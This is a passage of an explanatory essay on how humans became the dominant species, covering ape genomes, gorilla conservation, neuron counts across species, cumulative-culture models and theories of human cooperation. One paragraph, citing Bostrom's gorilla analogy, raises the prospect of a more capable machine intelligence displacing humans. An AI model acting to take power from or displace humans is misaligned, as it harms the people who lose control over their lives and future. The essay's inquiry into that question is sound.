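# Human dominance over other species, and what it tells us about a new dominant intelligence

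## What does it mean to call a species unremarkable, extraordinary or dominant?

Biologists and journalists often call humans the dominant species on Earth. A species is dominant in this sense when it controls a large share of land, energy or living matter and has power over whether other species survive. This is different from rank within a group, as when one male chimpanzee outranks another. Humans are much like the other great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) in body and genes, but humans fit this definition of dominance and no other ape comes near it.

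Geneticists can measure how similar humans are to other apes. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced nearly the whole genomes of six ape species: chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, two species of orangutan, and the siamang, a gibbon. They counted between 22,114 and 23,735 protein-coding genes in each, and slightly more than a thousand that the apes seem to have gained, duplicated or lost relative to humans. By their dating, the human and chimpanzee lines split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. They also found more divergence than earlier work had, with between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome failing to align one-to-one with another's, partly because some stretches change fast and partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align. Some of the genes found only in humans are linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Humans therefore have mostly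 the same genes as other apes, plus a few additions that may matter a good deal.

The gorillas' recent history illustrates what human dominance means. Mountain gorillas live in the Virunga volcanoes, where Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, and in one Ugandan national park. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) reports that there were fewer than 620 in the 1980s. Censuses in 2015 and 2018 found 1,063, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), and a Ugandan wildlife official told the agency that preliminary data from a new count show further growth. He credits conservation, including a scheme that gives nearby communities a share of what tourists pay to see the animals, but lists diseases caught from people among the biggest remaining threats. The eastern lowland gorilla, a close relative, has declined by about 60 percent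 over the past twenty years, to fewer than 7,000; Deutschlandfunk names poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict as the causes. The difference between the two populations lay mostly in what people did around them, and little about the gorillas themselves seems to explain it.

Humans therefore have a fairly ordinary set of ape genes, yet they decide whether other apes survive. These two claims seem to contradict each other.

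### Traits, process and effects

A species can be both ordinary and extraordinary, because the words can apply to three separate things: its traits, the process that produced those traits, and its effects on the rest of the world. People arguing over whether humans are special tend to switch between these without noticing.

In *Human Evolutionary Exceptionalism*, an essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Michael McCullough (2014) grants that humans have exceptional traits, including long lives, small guts, large brains, open-ended language and a readiness to help strangers. But he objects to the assumption that exceptional traits must come from an exceptional kind of evolution.

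Cooking is one of McCullough's cases. Early humans learned to control fire and passed the knowledge on, so each generation had cooked food, which is easier to digest. Natural selection then favoured mutations that shrank the gut, teeth and jaw muscles, because this freed resources for the rest of the body, including the brain. Some theorists describe this sort of feedback, in which a species alters its surroundings and the altered surroundings change what selection favours, as a neglected evolutionary process that works alongside natural selection. McCullough disagrees, arguing that cooking changed which genetic variants were advantageous, but didn't create the variants, and that natural selection still filtered them.

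McCullough likewise considers language an astonishing trait that arose in an ordinary way. Some biologists class it with the "major transitions" of evolution, which are changes in how organisms package and transmit genetic information, such as the union of genes into chromosomes. McCullough does not, because the information in a sentence is stored in minds, not chromosomes.

*Humans as Model Organisms*, by the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2017), reports the anthropologist Rob Boyd's view that human numbers, spread and ecological impact have been extraordinary since the late Pleistocene, the last stretch of the ice ages, and need a special explanation. One candidate is cultural group selection, in which groups with more effective customs prevail over groups with less effective ones. Its defenders think it is strong only under conditions that humans, and perhaps some extinct relatives, have met.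 Sterelny thinks biologists can learn from this exception by asking what prevented other lineages from evolving cooperation and communication to the same degree, if these are beneficial in so many environments.

Resolving the puzzle about gorillas does not require settling the dispute over process. Humans can be like other apes in most traits and still decide whether gorillas survive, because the size of an effect need not match the size of the difference that causes it. A strain of influenza, for example, may differ from last year's by a handful of mutations and infect many times as many people. This still leaves open how a brain on the ordinary primate plan and knowledge that accumulates over generations could lead to so much power.

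### Every species is unique

Every species has a set of traits that no other species has, or it would not count as a separate species. The anthropologist Robert Foley made this point in the title of his 1987 book, *Another Unique Species*. Listing things that only humans do is a common way to defend human specialness, but by itself such a list doesn't show that humans are important or successful. *The Manifold Challenges to Understanding Human Success* (Desmond and Ramsey, 2023), the introduction to the essay collection *Human Success*, takes up the point and calls a purely descriptive idea of human uniqueness almost trivial.

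When the physicist Lawrence Krauss convened a meeting on human origins, people asked him what was so unusual about humans, given that bees and giraffes have special traits too. As he recounts in Scientific American's *Human Uniqueness and the Future* (2010), he replied with figures from his colleague Kim Hill: before the invention of agriculture there may already have been some 70 million humans, spread more widely than any other large vertebrate. This is a good answer, but it shifts the subject from traits to effects. A giraffe's neck is as distinctive as human speech, but humans have spread much further than giraffes, even settling the Arctic.

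The evidence of humans' effects is much harder to dismiss than a list of distinctive traits. Rob Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Thomas Morgan, writing for the website Becoming Human, compare humans with the vertebrates that have evolved over about 350 million years and call humans outliers against all of them. Six million years ago, they write, human ancestors occupied a modest range of African habitats, much as other apes did. Modern humans left Africa about 60,000 years ago and came to occupy every land habitat except Antarctica and a few remote islands. Living humans weigh about eight times as much as all wild land vertebrates combined. The abstract of *The emergence of human uniqueness* gives the same ratio and calls the result "a spectacular evolutionary anomaly".

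Claims that humans are unique persist partly because people use them to support moral judgments. Desmond and Ramsey point out that the legal distinction between human rights and animal rights presupposes some idea of what sets humans apart. Even Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical critic of discrimination by species, would generally save a healthy human before a healthy animal. People can also use the idea that some capacity sets humans apart to excuse exploiting animals, or other people they judge to lack that capacity. These moral uses have no bearing on how biologically unusual humans are, though they may explain why people argue about the question so heatedly.

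### Measures of success, and how they disagree

If humans stand out for their effects, biologists need a way to measure those effects. Desmond and Ramsey discuss geographic range, population size, and ecological dominance, which can be measured as the share of an ecosystem's biological production that a species consumes. Another possible measure is persistence, or how long a species lasts. These measures rank species differently.

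Tardigrades, or water bears, are eight-legged animals about four orders of magnitude smaller than a human. They are widespread and numerous, yet they hardly compete with humans for anything and are more or less untouched by human evolution. The comparison is a little loose, since tardigrades are a whole phylum and humans a single species, and many species will naturally cover more ground than one. Even so, an animal can rank highly on population or range while controlling almost nothing.

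Desmond and Ramsey remark that no other large animal approaches humans in population or ecological weight, except perhaps the animals that humans breed to eat. Livestock would rank near the top by numbers alone, but humans decide when those animals breed and die, so their abundance is a measure of human dominance.

Ranked by persistence, *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, comes above *Homo sapiens*. It lasted about two million years, longer than modern humans have existed so far, and spread far beyond the range of any earlier human relative. The anthropologist Susan Antón, whose chapter Desmond and Ramsey summarise, suggests that developmental plasticity, the capacity of bodies to grow in ways that suit their environment, may partly explain this spread. *Homo erectus* had longer gaps between births than modern humans and lived at much lower densities. Because it is extinct, it has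 no place in a ranking by present control of the planet, and its extinction shows that a wide range and a long history do not guarantee a species' survival.

The biologist Edward O. Wilson (1990), in *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems*, dealt with the disagreement by defining success and dominance separately. He defined success as how long a clade (a species and all its descendants) lasts, and dominance as abundance that lets a clade control the appropriation of living matter and energy. By these definitions, modern humans are dominant but have not yet shown that they are successful.

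Wilson's main examples, the social insects, make up a small share of species but are dominant on land. In *What Does E.O. Wilson Mean By a "Social Conquest of the Earth"*, he told the science writer Carl Zimmer that the most advanced of them make up about 3 percent of known animal species but more than half the biomass in most land habitats (presumably animal biomass, since plants would far outweigh the insects). Harvard Magazine's *Stinging the Dinosaurs*, an account of his work with Bert Hölldobler, says social insect colonies have been dominant on land for at least 50 million years. Ants and humans can both be dominant because they operate at different sizes. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson's New Take on Human Nature*, he assigns ants their microhabitats and humans the "macroworld". A claim of dominance therefore needs to specify a scale, which for humans is that of large animals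 and whole landscapes.

In a passage that Desmond and Ramsey quote, Wilson warned that "success" and "dominance" carry the history of Western culture with them and are "risky words to use in biology". He kept them anyway. He argued that they mark a biological difference, because some kinds of organism really are successful and dominant, and that nobody would welcome new terms if he invented them.

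Measuring a species' dominance can turn into praising it. Charles Darwin noticed a similar problem in 1854, when he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that the wish to compare all animals with humans "as supreme" caused confusion. Older textbooks divided the past into an Age of Reptiles and an Age of Mammals, which makes it easy, though not logical, to conclude that each ruling group improved on the one before. Desmond and Ramsey insist that success does not imply progress, since a thriving opossum is not the high point of marsupial evolution. The same caution applies to any future dominant species, because displacing humans would not show that it was morally better.

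### Terms for reasoning from a single case

Humans know of only one history of life and one species like themselves, so they can't easily tell a typical outcome from a rare one. Five terms help keep the reasoning clear.

The *mediocrity principle* is the assumption that one's own case is typical of its class unless there is evidence to the contrary. A traveller whose first train in a new country runs twenty minutes late applies the principle if she expects the next one to be late too. A week of punctual trains should lead her to drop that assumption.

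*Human exceptionalism* is the belief that humans differ from all other species in a way that puts them above or outside the rules that apply to the rest. It resembles the reasoning of a driver who agrees that speed limits prevent accidents but thinks his own skill exempts him. Humans' large effects do not by themselves show that the belief is true, because an extreme case can still follow the general rule.

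A *prior* is the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence about the particular case. A doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a certain disease starts from 1 percent before she sees any test result. Suppose the test detects 90 percent of the sick and wrongly flags 9 percent of the healthy. Among a thousand patients, it will flag 9 of the 10 who are sick and about 89 of the 990 who are not, so a positive result raises the probability to only about 9 percent, far lower than someone who ignored the prior would estimate.

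The prior usually comes from the frequency of an outcome in a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which the new case is compared. An insurer pricing a seventeen-year-old's first policy will get one accident rate from "drivers in this town" and a much higher one from "drivers under twenty". Humans belong to many classes, including primates, large mammals, social animals and toolmakers, and the frequency of dominance differs in each.

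An *observation selection effect* is a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Everyone who describes their own parachute failing survived it, so their stories make the accident sound more survivable than it is. Similarly, only a lineage that has evolved intelligent minds can ask how likely such minds were to evolve.

These terms let us ask two questions about human dominance without assuming the answer to either. The first is whether a history of life like Earth's tends to produce a species as successful as humans, or whether humans are the result of a rare accident and are now looking back on it. The second is what human success implies about a successor. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the position of humans relative to a more capable machine with that of gorillas relative to humans. This raises the question of whether a new dominant intelligence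 would be benign, in the sense that those already present would keep their lives, their means of living and some say over their future.

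## How did an ordinary primate become the dominant species?

The usual explanation for human dominance is the human brain, so it matters how unusual that brain is. For decades, textbooks stated that it contained 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls informally surveying senior neuroscientists in 2007. Most believed the figures were settled, but none could cite an original source. As far as she could tell, nobody had directly estimated the number of neurons in a whole human brain.

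### Counting the neurons

Neurons are hard to count because their density varies so much across the brain that a few thin slices under a microscope may not represent the whole. Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent solved this problem by destroying the structure of the tissue before counting. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researchers cut a brain into blocks, weigh each block and grind it in detergent to make a suspension of loose cell nuclei. They stain the DNA, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in a tiny measured drop. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei is the number of cells. They then use an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons.

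Suppose a 100-nanolitre drop holds 200 nuclei and the whole suspension measures 50 millilitres, or 500,000 drops. The block then contained 100 million cells. If 30 percent of the nuclei take up the antibody, 30 million of those cells were neurons.

Herculano-Houzel's group used this method on four adult male brains and found an average of 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates from the spread among those four that the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, and he finds no clear explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure and stresses how difficult it is to study human brains after death. The comparison with other species matters more for explaining dominance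 than the exact number does, and the differences between species are much larger than Goriely's margin of error.

Rodent species with more neurons also have larger ones, so brain mass rises faster than the number of neurons. It rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Primate neurons stay about the same size as their number increases, so the exponent is 1.056, and a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy.

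A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a brain of 52 grams, while a capybara, a rodent, has 1.6 billion in a brain of 75 grams. The gap widens with size. A rodent brain as heavy as a human one, about 1.5 kilograms, would contain only 12 billion neurons. It would have to weigh 35 kilograms, nearly four times as much as a blue whale's brain, to hold the 86 billion neurons of a human brain.

Herculano-Houzel worked out the primate rule without human data and then checked humans against it. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5-kilogram primate brain, close to the 86 billion that her group counted. The fit is looser for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons there, but her group counted 16 billion. She describes this as slightly below expectations, which seems to understate a shortfall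 of about a third, though Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues treat 16 billion as normal for a primate cortex of that mass. Either way, humans don't have more neurons than expected for a primate brain of their size.

An older argument that the human brain is special compared its size with the body's. Human brains are seven to eight times as heavy as expected for a typical mammal of our weight, the highest ratio of any mammal. But capuchins have a higher ratio than gorillas and do worse on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel suspects that gorillas and orangutans are the outliers, having evolved unusually large bodies for their brains.

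Humans have the largest brain of any primate, and so the most neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that presumably keeps other apes from having more neurons. Cooking is an obvious candidate for how they did it.

### Elephants and whales

The total number of neurons in the brain can't explain why people are cleverer than elephants, because elephants have more. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports neuron counts for one adult male African elephant. Its brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and contained 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons,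 about a third of the human number. The team suspects that the enormous cerebellum handles signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

This finding narrowed the theory. Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to a species' cognitive ability, but by that measure the elephant ranks well above humans. The team concluded that human cognitive superiority goes with the number in the cortex alone. The revision is sensible, since the cortex does much of what people mean by thinking. But the team made it after seeing the elephant data, so it needs to be tested on other large-brained animals.

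Whales are the natural test of whether the number of cortical neurons explains human cognitive superiority, and the evidence from them conflicts. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales, a species of large dolphin. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of a mammal's cortex. They used stereology, counting the cells inside small sampled boxes of tissue and multiplying up to the full volume. They put the whales' total at almost twice the human number and concluded that cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are cognitively superior.

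Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think that such estimates are far too high. An earlier stereological study had estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza's team ground up half the brain of one minke whale, doubled the result and got 3.2 billion. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling in the earlier study, which counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per sampling box, although neuron density varies almost fourfold across the whale's cortex. The two methods roughly agree on the number of other cells, which are far more common and so less likely to be missing from a small box. The pilot whale estimate is also based on few neurons, an average of 198 counted per animal.

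This is a good argument, but it doesn't settle the matter. The team had only one whale, which wasn't a pilot whale, and its members include Herculano-Houzel, whose theory would be in doubt if the high counts were right. Its figure for pilot whales, about 3 billion cortical neurons, is only a prediction based on the rule for the whales' hoofed relatives. Human counts vary as well. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. Even the lowest is nearly twice the elephant's number.

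| Brain | Mass | All neurons | Cortical neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent of human brain size (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion | Herculano-Houzel |
| Primate of human brain size (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion | Herculano-Houzel |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion | Herculano-Houzel |
| African elephant (one animal) | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
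| Minke whale (one animal) | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Pilot whale (ten animals, stereology) | 3.6 kg | no estimate | 37.2 billion | Mortensen and colleagues |

The dispute matters less for dominance than for neuroscience. If the higher figure is right, the ten pilot whales had far more cortical neurons than the Faroe Islanders who hunted them, so having more cortical neurons is not enough to make a species dominant.

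### What a count leaves out

Two brains with the same number of neurons can differ in how the cells grow, branch and connect. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, agrees that humans have a typical number of neurons for a primate brain of that size, but points out that the size itself is very unusual. A human cortex has about twice as many neurons as that of any other great ape, a difference of about 8 billion. A human fetus produces its cortical neurons in about 112 days, so it produces the extra 8 billion at an average rate of almost 3 million an hour.

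Part of the explanation seems to be timing. Early in brain development, founder cells multiply quickly, then turn into slower-dividing stem cells that produce neurons. Researchers can't study this in ape fetuses, so they use organoids, small pieces of tissue that are grown from stem cells and develop somewhat like a fetal brain. Founder cells switch later in human organoids than in chimpanzee or gorilla organoids, which leaves more of them to produce neurons. One extra doubling before the switch would give twice as many cells at every later stage, so a short delay could explain a large difference in the adult brain.

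Some of the genes involved are duplicates that arose recently. Humans have three working genes called *NOTCH2NL*, and when researchers disabled two of them in human organoids, the stem cells turned into neurons too early. Lancaster reports that other apes carry only a single nonfunctional version. However, *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* concludes that this gene family most likely expanded separately in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. If so, duplication alone can't have set humans apart, though the human copies may do something the others do not.

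Human neurons also have longer and more elaborate branches than chimpanzee neurons in every part of the cortex that researchers have compared. The long-distance wiring differs too. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to trace 18 bundles of nerve fibres that humans, chimpanzees and macaque monkeys share. They described each point on the cortex by how strongly it connects to each bundle, then looked for the closest match to every human point in the other two species. The poorest matches clustered in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and towards the back of the head. Past imaging studies have tied these areas to language and thinking about other people. Researchers have more often looked for human uniqueness in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

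One of the clearest differences in that study was in the arcuate fascicle, the main fibre tract for language. In humans it extends into the middle temporal gyrus, part of the temporal lobe, but the team found no such extension in the best-matching parts of chimpanzee brains. *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees* reports finer post-mortem scans that do show the connection in chimpanzees, though it is weaker than in humans. The human version therefore probably evolved by strengthening an existing tract.

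These findings are a fair objection to treating the human brain as just a large primate brain. But most of them are differences of degree, in the number of cells, the length of branches or the thickness of a tract. They make it plausible that humans can learn and communicate things that chimpanzees cannot, though they don't explain how a modest difference in learning could lead to one ape species deciding whether the others survive.

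### Knowledge that accumulates

Wild apes use tools and train their young to use them, but humans have far more cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this accumulation matters more to human success than raw problem-solving ability. A commenter summarizing the book on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that most people can learn arithmetic, but few would have invented Arabic numerals on their own. The commenter also admits that a physics degree would be little help in making bronze from scratch.

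*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a simple model of when skills accumulate and when they fade. In a group with *N* learners of a craft such as basket-making, every learner tries to copy the best basket-maker of the previous generation. Copying is imperfect, so the typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α. Results also vary, with a spread β, so occasionally a learner does better than the expert through luck or a useful mistake. The next generation then copies the best of these learners.

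A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt tends to be better. Henrich assumed that the results of copying follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail on the high side. The average learner then ends up at the expert's level minus α plus 0.577β, where 0.577 is a constant that belongs to the curve. The best of *N* learners is expected to beat that average by β times the natural logarithm of *N*. Since the best learner becomes the next expert, the mean skill of the group changes in each generation by:

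change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the skill lost in copying, and the second is the skill the group gains by having many learners and following the best one. Skill holds steady when the two cancel out, which happens when ln *N* equals α/β − 0.577.

If α is seven times β for a particular craft, the break-even point is ln *N* = 6.423, or about 616 learners. In a group of 500, the gain is 6.79β and the loss is 7β, so mean skill falls by about 0.21β per generation. In a group of 700, the gain is 7.13β, so mean skill rises by about 0.13β per generation. Either change would be hard to notice within a lifetime, but after fifty generations the smaller group has lost more than 10β and the larger one has gained more than 6β, even though people in both groups are equally able.

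The same holds for a small change in how well people copy. If slightly better teaching or imitation reduces the ratio from 7 to 6.75, the break-even point drops from 616 learners to about 480. A group of 500 that was slowly losing its skills now slowly improves them. After many generations, this change of less than 4 percent could produce an outcome that an observer might attribute to a huge difference in ability. Similarly, a slight advantage over other apes in copying could have taken human ancestors from usually losing their inventions to building on them. This would explain much of how mostly ordinary traits could have such a large effect.

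Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia after the last ice age. At the time of European contact, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools but later stopped. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to keep up its more difficult crafts.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed both the model and the evidence for it in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that people in small-scale societies often learn crafts from their parents and do not all seek out the most skilled person in the population. They also found the evidence inconsistent, especially for hunter-gatherers, among whom larger populations do not reliably have more complex tools. Simple tools can be a sensible response to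 local conditions, and a group may stop making a tool because it no longer needs it.

These are serious objections to using population size to explain particular episodes in prehistory. They weaken the idea of a threshold less, because the sign of the change also depends on α and β, and better copying can make the change positive in a group of any size. But population is the part of the model that archaeologists can at least roughly estimate. If it turns out to predict little, the model will still be a good illustration of how a small difference could have large effects, but there will be little evidence that human history followed this particular formula.

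### Competition and cooperation

Henrich's model starts with people who are already good at copying and willing to learn from each other. Two older theories are attempts to explain where these traits came from.

The biologist Richard Alexander argued that as human ancestors gradually mastered the "hostile forces of nature", such as predators, hunger and bad weather, other people became the main obstacle to survival and reproduction. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) developed this into a fuller model in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. Chimpanzees already compete in coalitions held together by kinship and exchanged favours. Once such an ape has little to fear from its surroundings, its prospects depend mostly on outwitting rivals and keeping allies. Its rivals are under the same pressure, so each gain in intelligence makes further gains useful. By contrast,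 selection for a skill like cracking nuts would tail off once an ape was good at it, because the task doesn't get harder as apes improve.

CARTA's *Ecological Dominance*, an entry in an online catalogue of differences between humans and other apes, dates ecological dominance to *Homo erectus*, about 1.8 million years ago. The term here means relative freedom from outside threats, which is much easier to achieve than power over whether other species survive. The entry places dominance before, or at the same time as, the increase in brain size. If that order is right, high intelligence was partly a result of ecological dominance, whereas the usual account is that intelligence led to dominance.

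The difficulty is explaining how a smaller-brained ancestor mastered nature in the first place, since fire, weapons and group defence all take some intelligence. The theory needs a loop in which a little mastery leads to a little more social competition, which leads to better minds and further mastery. Flinn and colleagues describe such a self-reinforcing process, but they concede that strong or direct tests are difficult with current data.

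Orcas are an awkward case for Alexander's theory. They have no natural predators, live in stable groups and pass on hunting techniques, yet they control little beyond their prey. Alexander's defenders could reply that orcas lack the rivalry between coalitions that the theory requires, or that an animal without hands has few ways to turn intelligence into power. Both replies are reasonable, but each adds a condition that makes the theory harder to test against other species.

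*Human uniqueness* (Bingham, 1999) starts from the observation that many animals help their relatives, but humans also cooperate extensively with people who are not close kin. Cheating is the usual obstacle to such cooperation, because an individual who takes the benefits without contributing does better than one who contributes, and anyone who tries to punish the cheat risks injury. Bingham proposes that early members of the genus *Homo* became so good at throwing and clubbing that they could injure or kill one another from a distance. Many individuals could then share the risk of punishing a cheat, which made it much less dangerous for each of them.

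An invented example shows why distance matters. Suppose it takes ten blows to subdue a cheat, who lands one blow in each round of fighting. A lone punisher takes ten blows. If ten punishers have to fight at close quarters, one at a time, the fight still lasts ten rounds and each of them takes one blow. If all ten can throw stones at once, the fight is over in one round and they take one blow between them, an average of a tenth of a blow each. With so little harm to expect, they may find it worth punishing even a fairly small offence.

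Bingham argues that once people could punish others at little risk to themselves, cooperation could spread well beyond the family, and language and cumulative knowledge followed. Individuals had more reason to share information when they could punish liars and freeloaders. He also expects better weapons to lead to larger political units, because they let larger coalitions enforce their rules.

He also claims that this kind of enforcement is both necessary and sufficient for all the major elements of human uniqueness. That is a very strong claim to base on one lineage. Chimpanzees also throw things at each other, as CARTA notes, so the argument depends on how accurate and dangerous the throwing had to be. It is also not obvious that an ape that could throw well would acquire language.

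Bingham and Alexander disagree mainly about what started the process. Alexander argues that it was relief from predators and hunger, which left humans competing more with each other, while Bingham argues that it was a new way of enforcing cooperation. Both theories place the crucial change about two million years ago, near the origin of *Homo*, where the fossil record is too coarse to show easily which came first. They could also both be partly right, since stones that can drive off a leopard can also deter people from cheating.

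### Does the smarter animal win?

None of these theories implies that the more intelligent of two species will generally control the other. Many people assume it anyway, because humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and have power over them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post its author describes as underinformed musings, notes that this is only one pair of species and considers others. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards and lions, yet they don't control either, and these cats fairly often kill them. Chimpanzees also don't control whether mice breed in their forests.

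Animals don't form a hierarchy in which each species controls the less intelligent ones, as we would expect if control rose in proportion to intelligence. A capuchin has more than twice as many neurons as a capybara but doesn't control what happens to capybaras. According to Herculano-Houzel, gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. Humans decide the fate of gorillas, but gorillas have no comparable power over baboons, which are far more widespread. Ants have tiny brains but are dominant at their own scale.

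Individual contests between animals don't always favour the cleverer side either. A commenter on the same post brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. In a well-known version, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who plainly cannot steer will beat one who can think the situation through, because the thinker's best response is to swerve. A hiker who backs away from a bear is in a similar position. But this applies mainly to direct confrontations, and humans have rarely needed those to gain power over other species. For example, farmers can drive gorillas out of a forest by clearing it, without confronting them.

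The post concludes that humans have crossed some qualitative threshold, and that intelligence makes little difference to control until a species crosses it. Readers suggested many candidates for the threshold, including knowledge that accumulates over generations, large-scale cooperation, weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and stored food and shelter. Herculano-Houzel allows for a threshold inside the brain, since neurons work in combination and the same threefold increase might do more for a brain that is already large. Any of these would explain why chimpanzees have so little control over leopards. But only one lineage has crossed the threshold, so we can't tell from the comparison which candidate is right.

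Intelligence is also a poor explanation for the timing of human dominance. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old and began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so people with roughly modern brains spent more than nine-tenths of their history without farms, cities or writing. Hunter-gatherers did have fire and ways of preparing food that no other ape could match, and they probably helped to wipe out many of the largest land animals before anyone planted a crop. The writer David Chapman, whom another commenter on the post quotes, therefore goes too far when he claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Still, for much of that time they were few and had little power over whole ecosystems. Chapman is more convincing about the industrial revolution, when human power grew within a few generations, much too quickly for a change in innate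 intelligence to explain it.

So differences in innate intelligence can't account for most of the growth in human power over time, but they explain much better why humans rather than chimpanzees went through that growth. Apes that live with people and are trained for years can learn many symbols and combine several of them, but as Lancaster notes, none has produced sentences that embed one idea inside another, or asked endless questions as a child does. They are surrounded by human culture but absorb very little of it. A human brought up by chimpanzees would have a human brain but no human culture, and would probably have little more influence over the forest than the chimpanzees do.

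Individual intelligence therefore looks necessary for human dominance but far from sufficient. It probably helped mainly by letting people learn from each other accurately enough, and cooperate widely enough, for knowledge to accumulate. Most of the power came from this knowledge and the number of people using it together. It is hard to say exactly how much each factor contributed, because humans had large brains, skilled hands, coalitions and accurate copying all at once, and no other species has lacked just one of them.

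## Was a species like ours a likely outcome of evolution?

As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth to have built a technological civilisation. Such a species may be so unlikely that evolution would almost certainly not produce one if life started again, or humans may simply have been the first. If humans were a freak event, their dominance is a poor guide to what usually happens.

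People who debate the likelihood of "intelligent life" are often answering different questions. One is how likely animals are to evolve intelligence in the modest sense of solving unfamiliar problems, as crows and chimpanzees do. Another is how likely intelligent animals are to give rise to a species with advanced technology. A third is how likely either outcome is on a given planet, which also depends on whether life starts there and evolves beyond single cells. Intelligence could be common among animals even if very few planets have animals.

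### Contingency and convergence

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case that humans were a fluke. His book *Wonderful Life* is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed with animals from about 500 million years ago, many of them unlike anything alive today. Most of their lineages died out. Gould thought that no observer at the time could have predicted which would survive, and that the ancestors of vertebrates could easily have died out too. His argument rests on contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Gould imagined replaying the "tape of life", and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) quotes his conclusion that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence" would appear again.

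Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, came to nearly the opposite view. He emphasised convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that eyes capable of forming images evolved perhaps 40 times. If only a limited number of ways of living work well, a replay of evolution would produce different species, but some of them would still see, fly and think. Conway Morris gave his 2003 book *Life's Solution* the subtitle *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. Both parts of the subtitle can be true, because something like humans could be bound to evolve on a planet like Earth even if such planets are very rare.

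There is good evidence of convergence in the evolution of intelligence. New Caledonian crows turn twigs and leaves into probes to fish out food, and crows in different areas make different designs, apparently by modifying older ones. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. At least one species of octopus carries the parts of a shelter and assembles them when needed. The octopus is the strongest evidence, because its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably, as Mills and colleagues put it, a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm, so octopuses must have evolved their intelligence separately.

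Fossil skulls suggest that much of this happened recently. *Moeritherium*, an elephant relative from about 35 million years ago, had a brain only about a fifth as large as expected for a mammal of its weight. The earliest whales also had small brains for their size. Tool use, social life and flexible problem-solving came together in at least eight groups: octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. This probably all happened within the last 100 million years or so, after animals had existed for several hundred million years.

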